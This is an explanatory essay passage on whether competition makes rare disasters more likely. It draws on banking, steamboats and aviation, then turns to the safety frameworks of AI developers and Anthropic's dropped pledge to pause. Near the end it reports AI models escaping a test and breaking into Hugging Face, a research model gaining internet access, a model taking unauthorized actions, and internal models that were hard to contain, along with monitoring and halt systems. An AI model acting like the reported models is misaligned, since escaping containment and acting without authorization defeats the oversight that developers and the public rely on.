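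The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000, most of them American or Russian. Arms control treaties and the end of the Cold War account for most of the decline. Rivals can evidently de-escalate in response to each other, as well as escalate. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert without waiting for an agreement, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded within days with cuts.

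Some of the conditions for another nuclear buildup have returned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and both have more in storage that they could put back on existing missiles. China had at least 600 warheads by 2025 and was adding about 100 a year. In 2023, a commission set up by the US Congress cited China's growing force as a reason to prepare to deploy more American warheads.

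In October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and within a week Russian President Vladimir Putin told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. The New START treaty limited how many warheads the United States and Russia deployed, but not how quickly they could launch them. In 2025 about 2,100 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, were on missiles ready to launch at short notice, so the danger from a false alarm existed even while the treaty was in force.

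## What do banking and transport show about competition and rare disasters?

Bank failures, unlike nuclear wars, are common enough for economists to study statistically, and there are also long records of boiler explosions and plane crashes. Competition has made disasters more likely in some of these industries, but passenger aviation is highly competitive and extremely safe.

### How to look skilled by selling insurance

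A tail risk is a very large loss that is very unlikely in any one trial. Investment managers can profit from a tail risk by selling protection against it, such as a promise to pay out if the stock market crashes. They collect premiums every year and pay nothing in most years, so they seem to be beating the market.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can raise a fund's returns in most years by risking a rare total loss. Suppose a fund holds $100 and sells contracts that each pay $1 if an event with a 5 percent chance happens this year. At fair odds, each contract costs 5 cents. By selling about 105 contracts, the fund collects $5.26 and now holds $105.26, just enough to pay every buyer. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has earned 5.3 percent on top of its ordinary return. If it does, the investors lose everything. The fund gains nothing on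 average, because a 95 percent chance of having $105.26 is worth $100.

A fund that does this every year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If it lasts, it will have grown 67 percent more than an ordinary fund. To show an extra 10 percent a year, it would have to take a 9.1 percent chance of ruin each year, and its chance of lasting ten years would be 38.6 percent.

Hedge funds typically charge 2 percent of the money they manage and 20 percent of the gains. In one of Foster and Young's examples, an unskilled manager with a $100 million fund fakes that extra 10 percent and can expect to collect more than $40 million in fees over ten years. A manager who could really produce those returns would collect just over $80 million. The unskilled manager needn't be a fraud, since someone who mistakes luck for skill can have the same record.

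Changing the pay scheme doesn't solve the problem. A manager who receives the 20 percent bonus only at the end of the ten years can still expect about $16.7 million from it, which is generous pay for no skill. Foster and Young give the expected bonus as $43.3 million, but that is the bonus if the fund survives. Penalties for bad results don't solve the problem either. Managers would have to set money aside to guarantee the penalty, and a skilled manager could earn more by investing that money privately. Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk would therefore keep out skilled ones too. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Investors also need to see what the manager is buying and selling.

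### Why rivals follow

An honest manager who only matches the market looks 5.3 percent a year worse than a rival who sells protection. After five years, there is a 77 percent chance that the rival is still in business and 29 percent ahead. Investors will start to move their money, and the honest manager can stop them by selling protection too. The rival can then regain the lead by accepting a 9.1 percent yearly chance of ruin instead of 5 percent.

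In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005), then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers at Jackson Hole that competition encourages investment managers to take tail risks. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries and faced little competition, but modern investment managers earn more when they outperform their peers. Investors also move money quickly into funds that beat the market but are slow to withdraw it from funds that lag, so managers gain more from a good year than they lose from a bad one. This encourages them to take risks, and tail risks are the easiest to hide from investors who see only periodic reports.

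Rajan also worried about herding. Managers who make the same bet as their peers can't fall far behind them, even if the bet fails. Suppose ten funds each have a 5 percent chance of ruin every year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they have all sold protection against the same crash, it is 5 percent. Each fund is no riskier to its own investors, but the danger to the economy is much greater. Rajan concluded that the financial system might now have a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown".

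In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, started instead from what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", after the Fed's chairman. This doctrine relied more on private interest and technological change.

One of Rajan's suggestions was to make managers invest some of their own wealth in the funds they run. This might deter a manager who is afraid of losing their savings. In Foster and Young's model, however, it doesn't drive out unskilled managers who care only about their average earnings.

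### Does competition make banks riskier?

A bank that fails loses its shareholders' money and the future profits that its license, or charter, entitles it to. Suppose a bank earns 2 a year by lending prudently, which makes its future profits worth 20 at a discount rate of 10 percent. It can also take a gamble that adds 3 to this year's expected profit but has a 20 percent chance of bankrupting it, in which case a government insurer repays the depositors. The bank declines because the gamble would cost it an expected 4 in future profits. If competition cuts its yearly profit to 1, its future profits are worth only 10, so the expected cost of the gamble falls to 2 and the bank takes it.

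Keeley (1990) used this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* to explain why American banks got into trouble in the 1980s after decades of stability. A 1988 working paper with the same title covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with less valuable charters took more risk and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. But a badly run bank may have both a low value and risky loans, so the correlation doesn't prove that competition was to blame.

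Rising interest rates, as well as competition, hurt the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which specialized in home mortgages. The FRBSF Weekly Letter *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989) describes the steep rise in rates from 1979 to 1981 as the catalyst. Thrifts had to pay savers more while many of their old mortgages still earned low fixed rates. Many became insolvent but stayed open, and like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's "nothing left to lose" case, they had little reason to be careful. By 1989, the government fund that insured them was insolvent by about $90 billion.

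Regulators could require banks to hold more capital, so that the owners have more to lose. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, argue that this works less well than it seems, because capital is expensive and holding it lowers the value of the charter. In the example, the bank that earns 1 a year faces an expected loss of 2 from a gamble worth 3. If the owners also had 5 of their own capital at stake, a 20 percent chance of losing it would raise the expected loss to 3. But if each unit of capital costs the bank 0.05 a year more than the capital earns, the bank's yearly profit falls to 0.75 and its future profits to 7.5, so the expected loss is only 2.5. The bank then needs 10 units of capital, rather than 5, before it stops gambling.

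Banks also compete for deposits by offering higher interest rates. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, even if every bank has just enough to lose to stay prudent, one bank can gain by offering savers slightly more and gambling with the deposits it attracts. Hellmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. The United States had such ceilings for more than 50 years under Regulation Q. Esteves (2020), in a survey for Portugal's central bank, notes that the ceilings became very controversial among economists from the mid-1960s, when they began to hold rates down permanently. A ceiling protects banks at the expense of savers, who may move their money to institutions that it doesn't cover.

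Competition for borrowers can have the opposite effect. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) point out that a bank's risk depends partly on what its borrowers do, and that borrowers take more risk when loans cost more. Suppose a business can earn a certain 12 percent on a loan, or take an even chance of earning 18 percent or losing the bank's money. If the bank charges 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business 7 percent and the risky one leaves it an average of 6.5 percent, so it chooses the safe project. If the bank charges 10 percent, the safe project leaves 2 percent and the risky one an average of 4 percent, so it chooses the risky one. More competition among banks would lower the interest rate and make the loan safer.

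Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) added that cheaper loans also leave banks with less income to absorb losses. A bank that borrows at 3 percent and makes 100 equal loans can survive six complete defaults if it charges 10 percent, but only one if it charges 5. In their model, as more banks enter a market, the risk of failure can fall at first because borrowers become more careful, then rise because the banks' profits are too small to cover even ordinary losses. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a similar effect, in which competition makes banks choose safer loans but still leaves them more likely to fail.

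*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2005) tested whether competition makes banks riskier or safer, using data on about 2,500 American banks and on banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. In both samples, banks were more likely to fail in more concentrated markets, where a few banks have most of the business. This supports the view that competition makes banks safer, but the few large banks in a concentrated market may still compete hard for customers.

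The wider evidence is inconclusive. Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on stability was close to zero. Competition may not matter, or it may help in some markets and hurt in others, as the U-shape would predict.

Studies that isolate a change in competition give clearer evidence that it increases risk. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used a nineteenth-century American law that required twice as much capital to open a national bank in towns of more than 6,000 people as in smaller ones. Where it was easier to open a bank, existing banks lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. Federal deposit insurance didn't exist yet, so it can't explain the result. Jiang, Levine and Lin studied the removal of barriers to banking between American states in the 1980s and 1990s, and also found that competition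 increased banks' risk. These studies are probably better guides to cause and effect than comparisons of concentrated and unconcentrated markets, though both studies concern the United States.

### The years before 2008

In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, though mortgage securities would do Citigroup more harm. A few weeks earlier, according to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's memoir, Prince had asked at a dinner whether regulators could order the banks to stop taking such risks. Like the hockey player who would gladly wear a helmet if the league required it, Prince wanted someone to restrain his rivals as well.

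There is also statistical evidence that mortgage lenders followed one another. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2012) found that when large new lenders entered a local market, the lenders already there lowered their lending standards.

The insurance company AIG closely resembled Foster and Young's example. It sold protection on nearly $80 billion of securities built largely from mortgages, collecting small premiums that seemed almost risk-free. When the securities lost value in 2008, AIG couldn't meet its obligations, which threatened the many banks that had bought its protection. The US government committed about $182 billion to rescue AIG.

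The Canadian bank Toronto-Dominion decided in 2005 to leave the business in complex structured products, while other banks stayed in. A chief executive who claims to have had no choice but to stay also has an obvious motive for saying so.

Rajan's explanation, that managers knowingly took hidden risks because of how they were paid, fits only part of the evidence. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the bank's shares did no better in the crisis and may have done worse. These executives lost a great deal of their own money. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at the home purchases of people who worked in mortgage securities and found little sign that they had seen the crash coming. Many seem to have believed that house prices would hold up. Competition may still have encouraged that belief, because firms that doubted it lost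 business for years before prices fell.

Valuable bank charters did not prevent the crisis either. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that charter values had risen substantially since the 1980s but restrained risk-taking less than before. They thought that higher capital and stricter supervision now provided much of that restraint instead, which looks too optimistic in hindsight.

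### Steamboats

American river steamboats were notorious for racing and for boiler explosions. In 1848 the US commissioner of patents counted 233 explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths. One of the worst destroyed the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed well over 100 people. The boat was new and had a reputation for speed, and witnesses said the captain had kept the steam pressure high at a landing so that it could pull away fast.

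Formal races probably caused only a small share of the explosions. The historian Louis Hunter, in *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949), thought their reputation for causing explosions was exaggerated, and investigators more often blamed poor boilers, careless engineers or too little water. The most famous race, between the *Robert E. Lee* and the *Natchez* in 1870, ended without an explosion. But surviving records don't give a cause for many of the accidents, so nobody can reliably estimate racing's share.

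Everyday competition for speed may have mattered more. On many boats, the engine drove the pump that supplied the boilers with water, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped to pick up passengers. An engineer who wanted a quick departure kept the fire burning anyway. The water level fell, parts of the boiler overheated, and the boiler could burst as the boat pulled away. Customers could see which boats left and arrived first, but not the condition of their boilers. A typical boat also lasted only about five years, so its owner had fewer future profits to protect than a bank with a valuable charter.

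Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July 1838. It required boiler inspections but set no real standard for them, and boat owners paid the inspectors. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but explosions continued. A much stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests, limited boiler pressure, and required licenses for engineers and pilots. It also created a corps of federal inspectors to enforce the rules. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years. The economist Richard Langlois and colleagues have argued that boats were already getting safer relative to the amount of traffic, so the law may not account for the whole decline.

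Rules also had little effect when inspectors or captains ignored a known weakness. In April 1865, the captain of the *Sultana* feared losing a profitable load of freed Union prisoners to another boat, so he had a leaking boiler patched instead of waiting for a proper repair. The boat wasn't racing when its boilers exploded. More than 2,000 people were aboard, and over 1,100 of them died.

### Airlines

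Airlines compete at least as hard as steamboat operators did, and their passengers are no better able to judge the condition of what they board. The United States stopped setting fares and routes after 1978, and many airlines have since gone bankrupt. Yet flying has become far safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

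Competitive pressure seems to have some effect on safety. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, later had more accidents. This resembles the charter-value argument in banking. But the overall accident rate kept falling after 1978, so other forces must have been stronger.

An airline crash is impossible to hide. Independent investigators usually find the cause and publish it, and the airline faces lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and frightened customers. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were their own fault but not after other crashes. An airline manager who saves money on maintenance is therefore much less likely to look skilled for ten years than a manager who sells protection against a market crash.

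Regulators also set minimum standards that every airline must meet, so a careful airline doesn't have to worry about rivals saving money by dropping below them. Pilots need licenses, new aircraft need certification, and a regulator can ground an unsafe fleet.

Airlines also learn from each other's near misses. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. Partly in response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to reveal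 near misses that Dillon and Tinsley's participants might have counted as successes.

Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come fairly close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years, including 85 times when they were dangerously close.

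### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers compete differently from airlines. A new model takes years to develop, and there are only two large makers of passenger jets. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up on designing an entirely new plane and decided within weeks to put new engines on its existing 737.

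The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed it. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

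A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. It also found that the FAA had left much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. Boeing resembled the laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe, who is slightly behind and gambles to catch up. But Airbus didn't lower its own standards in response, so the risk-taking didn't escalate further.

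The usual protections failed because Boeing knew much more about the software than the regulators, airlines or pilots did. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA still let it fly while Boeing worked on one. Regulators grounded the plane only after the second crash, for 20 months in the United States. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the training it had tried to avoid.

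### When competition makes disasters more likely

| Case | Who could see the danger in advance? | Who bore the loss? | Did warnings reach rivals or regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks before 2008 | Few people outside the firms, and often few inside | Shareholders, taxpayers and the wider economy | Some did, with little effect |
| Steamboats before 1852 | Mainly the crew | Mainly passengers and crew | Rarely |
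| Airlines today | Airline staff and regulators | Passengers and crew, but the airline also pays heavily | Usually |
| 737 MAX | Mainly Boeing | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Not clearly enough until after the crashes |

Competition raises the risk of rare disasters when customers can see the benefit of a risk, such as a higher return or an earlier arrival, but can't see the risk itself. The effect is stronger when the people who choose the risk are rewarded before the loss occurs, or have little to lose because profits are so thin. It is most dangerous to everyone else when rivals all make the same bet, as the banks did with mortgages.

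Competition can lower risk when a mistake quickly becomes public and costs the firm that made it more than it saved. It can also lower risk when lower prices lead customers to behave more safely, as in Boyd and de Nicoló's model. In aviation, strict minimum standards keep rivals from competing through the most dangerous cost cuts, and shared reports let each airline learn from the others' mistakes.

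But much of that learning came from crashes. Each one killed at most a few hundred people and left the rest of the industry intact to study the wreckage. Banks have had less chance to learn this way, because a crisis as large as 2008's comes only once in several decades. If the first disaster could destroy all the rivals, they would have to learn from near misses alone.

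## Are AI developers outbidding one another in risk?

Several large AI developers have written rules for what they may do if a rival takes more risk. By October 2025, thirteen developers had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for catastrophic dangers and which safeguards they will use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company with such a rule may decide to weaken its own.

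OpenAI's April 2025 rule is the most detailed. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

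In September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and that it might relax security for a model only slightly more capable than public models that are less secure. That February, it had written that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, while Microsoft and Amazon only hint at a comparison with rivals.

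Anthropic's wording has changed the most. In May 2025 it wrote that if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The version in force since July 2026, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

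Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI, too, was revising its safety framework because Astra, a model it had not yet released, was close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

### Three difficult judgments

Anthropic and OpenAI justify these clauses by arguing that a safeguard may achieve little once a rival has gone without it. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from one unguarded model, guarding a second may not stop many attacks. Safeguards also take money and time. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for the clauses, but Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about it.

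To use such a clause properly, a company must judge whether the rival's model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard, whether the rival lacks an equivalent one, and whether weakening its own safeguard would leave the total risk about the same. If its errors were independent, a company that got each judgment right 80 percent of the time would get all three right only about half the time.

It is hard for a company to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards, even when the model is its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without being sure that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Judging another company's safeguards is also hard, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders can't discover all of them by using the model.

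The answer to the third question depends on the kind of danger. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, but only 30 know about the rival's unguarded model and can use it. If a better-known company drops the same safeguard, the other 70 may get the help they need. Criminals may also do more with two unguarded models than they could with either alone.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If more people use models that give dangerous health advice, more people come to harm, whichever company released such a model first. The risks of losing control of different models also add up, and Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

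A company also saves money whenever it concludes that a rival is careless, so its errors will probably lean in that direction.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these clauses could weaken safety across the industry. One developer might drop an important safeguard and several others might follow at once. Or each company might make small reductions in its safeguards that look harmless on their own but add up to a large risk, as in the earlier example of 100 small steps.

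OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should limit how far competition weakens safeguards. If every company followed the same rule and judged its rivals accurately, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful developer. Safeguards would fall further only if that developer weakened its own for some other reason.

Errors of judgment can remove this limit. Suppose two companies start with safeguards of strength 100 and take turns matching each other, but each underestimates the strength of the other's safeguards by 10 percent. After six moves, the company that moved last is at about 53. If each company instead tries to stay 5 percent above its rival, the figure is about 71, so both still become less safe even though each is trying to be the safer one.

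### Fixed and moving baselines

The total risk from a model is very hard to measure, so comparing it with a baseline is often sensible. The dispute is about which baseline to use. A company could compare a new model with models from a fixed year, such as 2023, or with those its competitors offer today.

Suppose a company may release a model only if it adds no more than 0.15 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Three companies take turns releasing models, each adding 0.1 points to the existing risk. Every model passes if the increase is measured from the risk after the latest rival's release, but the second model already fails if the increase is measured from the risk in 2023, before these releases, because the first two models together add 0.2 points.

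The argument against a fixed baseline is that it can hold a company responsible for dangers it can't prevent. If models from 2026 are already helping people build weapons, a careful developer can't remove that help by refusing to release an equally capable model. But every developer can make the same argument, including the one whose conduct the others cite as justification.

A moving baseline can also raise safety. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Each improvement becomes the standard for the next system. The competitor clauses can instead make the industry's weakest safeguards the standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

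Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. It judges whether a model could help create new biological or chemical weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. But it may also partly justify going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. A decision that relies heavily on the comparison needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

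### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how this promise changed.

| Version | Rule on pausing and competitors |
|---|---|
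| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready; loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Safeguards may be lowered if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; the strongest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it remains free to pause |
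| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic still makes no general promise to pause, and narrows its definition of dangerously fast AI research |

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that one company can't keep the world safe alone. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

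Competition was only part of the explanation Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. And a company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards without government help, whatever its rivals did.

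Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They were critical of the change at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

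They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The physicist Max Tegmark blamed AI companies for the competitive pressure they now cite. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

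Critics and defenders also disagree about how firm the promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That overstates the exception in the 2023 version, which covered only an emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic added a much broader exception a year later.

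### Why the starting point matters

Anthropic's old and new policies both depended on what rivals did, but they had opposite defaults. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would keep strong safeguards unless it found that a rival lacked them. Under version 3.0, it will adopt the strongest safeguards if it has a clear lead or if its competitors also adopt them.

A company might hold back until it sees its rival press on, or press on until it has strong evidence of its rival's restraint. With perfect information, these two rules could lead to the same result. When companies know little about each other, two that follow the first rule will both hold back, while two that follow the second will both press on. In a coordination game, changing the default can therefore move everyone from the safe equilibrium to the dangerous one, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

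An appendix to the current policy sets out when Anthropic will do more. It concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
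| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety in this situation. For situations the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic makes only the weaker promise that it would strongly consider pausing.

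These rules may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. If such a model is imminent, the remaining question for the first row of the table is whether Anthropic has a clear lead. It probably doesn't, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

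### Signs of pressure in 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

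The employees' fears are evidence of danger, but they don't show that competition caused it. A company with no rivals might also build a model it couldn't control. The report shows that holding back a release may leave much of the danger in place, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper was right, the disbanding wouldn't by itself show that competition was the reason.

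Safeguards now use enough computing power to make competitive pressure to drop them plausible. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the company's use of computing power. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring could do about 20 percent more work.

### Pauses and restricted releases

Developers also held back several times in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost.

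| When | What the company did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | The model's hacking ability |
| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two security incidents |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | A security incident and Astra's hacking ability |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
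| October | Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a model trained without cyberattack material | Limiting misuse |
| November | Anthropic revealed a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Better security and alignment |

Anthropic's restriction in April allowed the selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could use a similar model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction delayed wide access by about two months. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. If competitors were near the trend, Anthropic could wait without losing its lead.

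OpenAI's August pause came after its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Two weeks later, the company's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI required stronger safeguards but still released the model.

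The second pause covered more of OpenAI's work. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes may reduce risk for much longer than the pause lasted.

Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents involving its own models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of them. The two companies paused within weeks of each other, but each had been alarmed by its own models, so it isn't clear that either was copying the other's restraint.

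Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the later delay wasn't a response to an incident. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect its model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead, if Anthropic had one. The company also plans to wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

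The Next Web reported that Moonshot's decision to leave out the cyberattack material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model was still far better at hacking than the old one, and in November the company published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can now download and modify it, and Moonshot can't take it back.

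These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence about whether competition reduces restraint, because nobody knows how long the pauses would have lasted without rivals. All the pauses were short, and a few weeks may be the longest a company will pause when its competitors are a few months behind.

### Which parts of the escalation are documented?

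There is good evidence that AI developers have written policies allowing them to match a rival's risk, but not that any have done so. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause on matching rivals.

Anthropic adopted its broad version of the clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. Much of this timing is explained by a deadline, because many developers had promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. The spread of the clauses is therefore weak evidence of matching, especially since companies can copy a rule without ever using it.

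The best evidence that rivals caused a change in safety policy comes from Anthropic, which named them as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. It was responding to what competitors might do rather than to a specific safeguard one had dropped. Its explanation calls for some caution because blaming competitors is convenient, as it was for bankers before 2008. But the explanation fits the coordination games described earlier, and Anthropic published it before the promise had required it to pause.

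The added risk is mostly inferred. Dropping a promise makes the world more dangerous only if the company would have kept it. If there was a 10 percent chance that Anthropic would have paused when its safeguards weren't ready, ending the promise removed only that chance, and perhaps some pressure on other companies. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause was unlikely.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Risk can be low and still rising. The review doesn't show how much of any rise came from competition, so it doesn't settle whether developers are outbidding one another in risk.

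AI developers have prepared to compete by taking more risk, and one has weakened an important promise partly because of its rivals. There is no well-documented case of a leading developer removing a working safeguard because a particular competitor had removed the same one. Such cases would be hard to find, since a company can skip a test or shorten a review without telling anyone.

### Can competition make AI safer?

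Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can earn a "trust premium" by attracting customers, business partners and skilled employees. If so, a company that cuts corners on safety may lose ground to its competitors.

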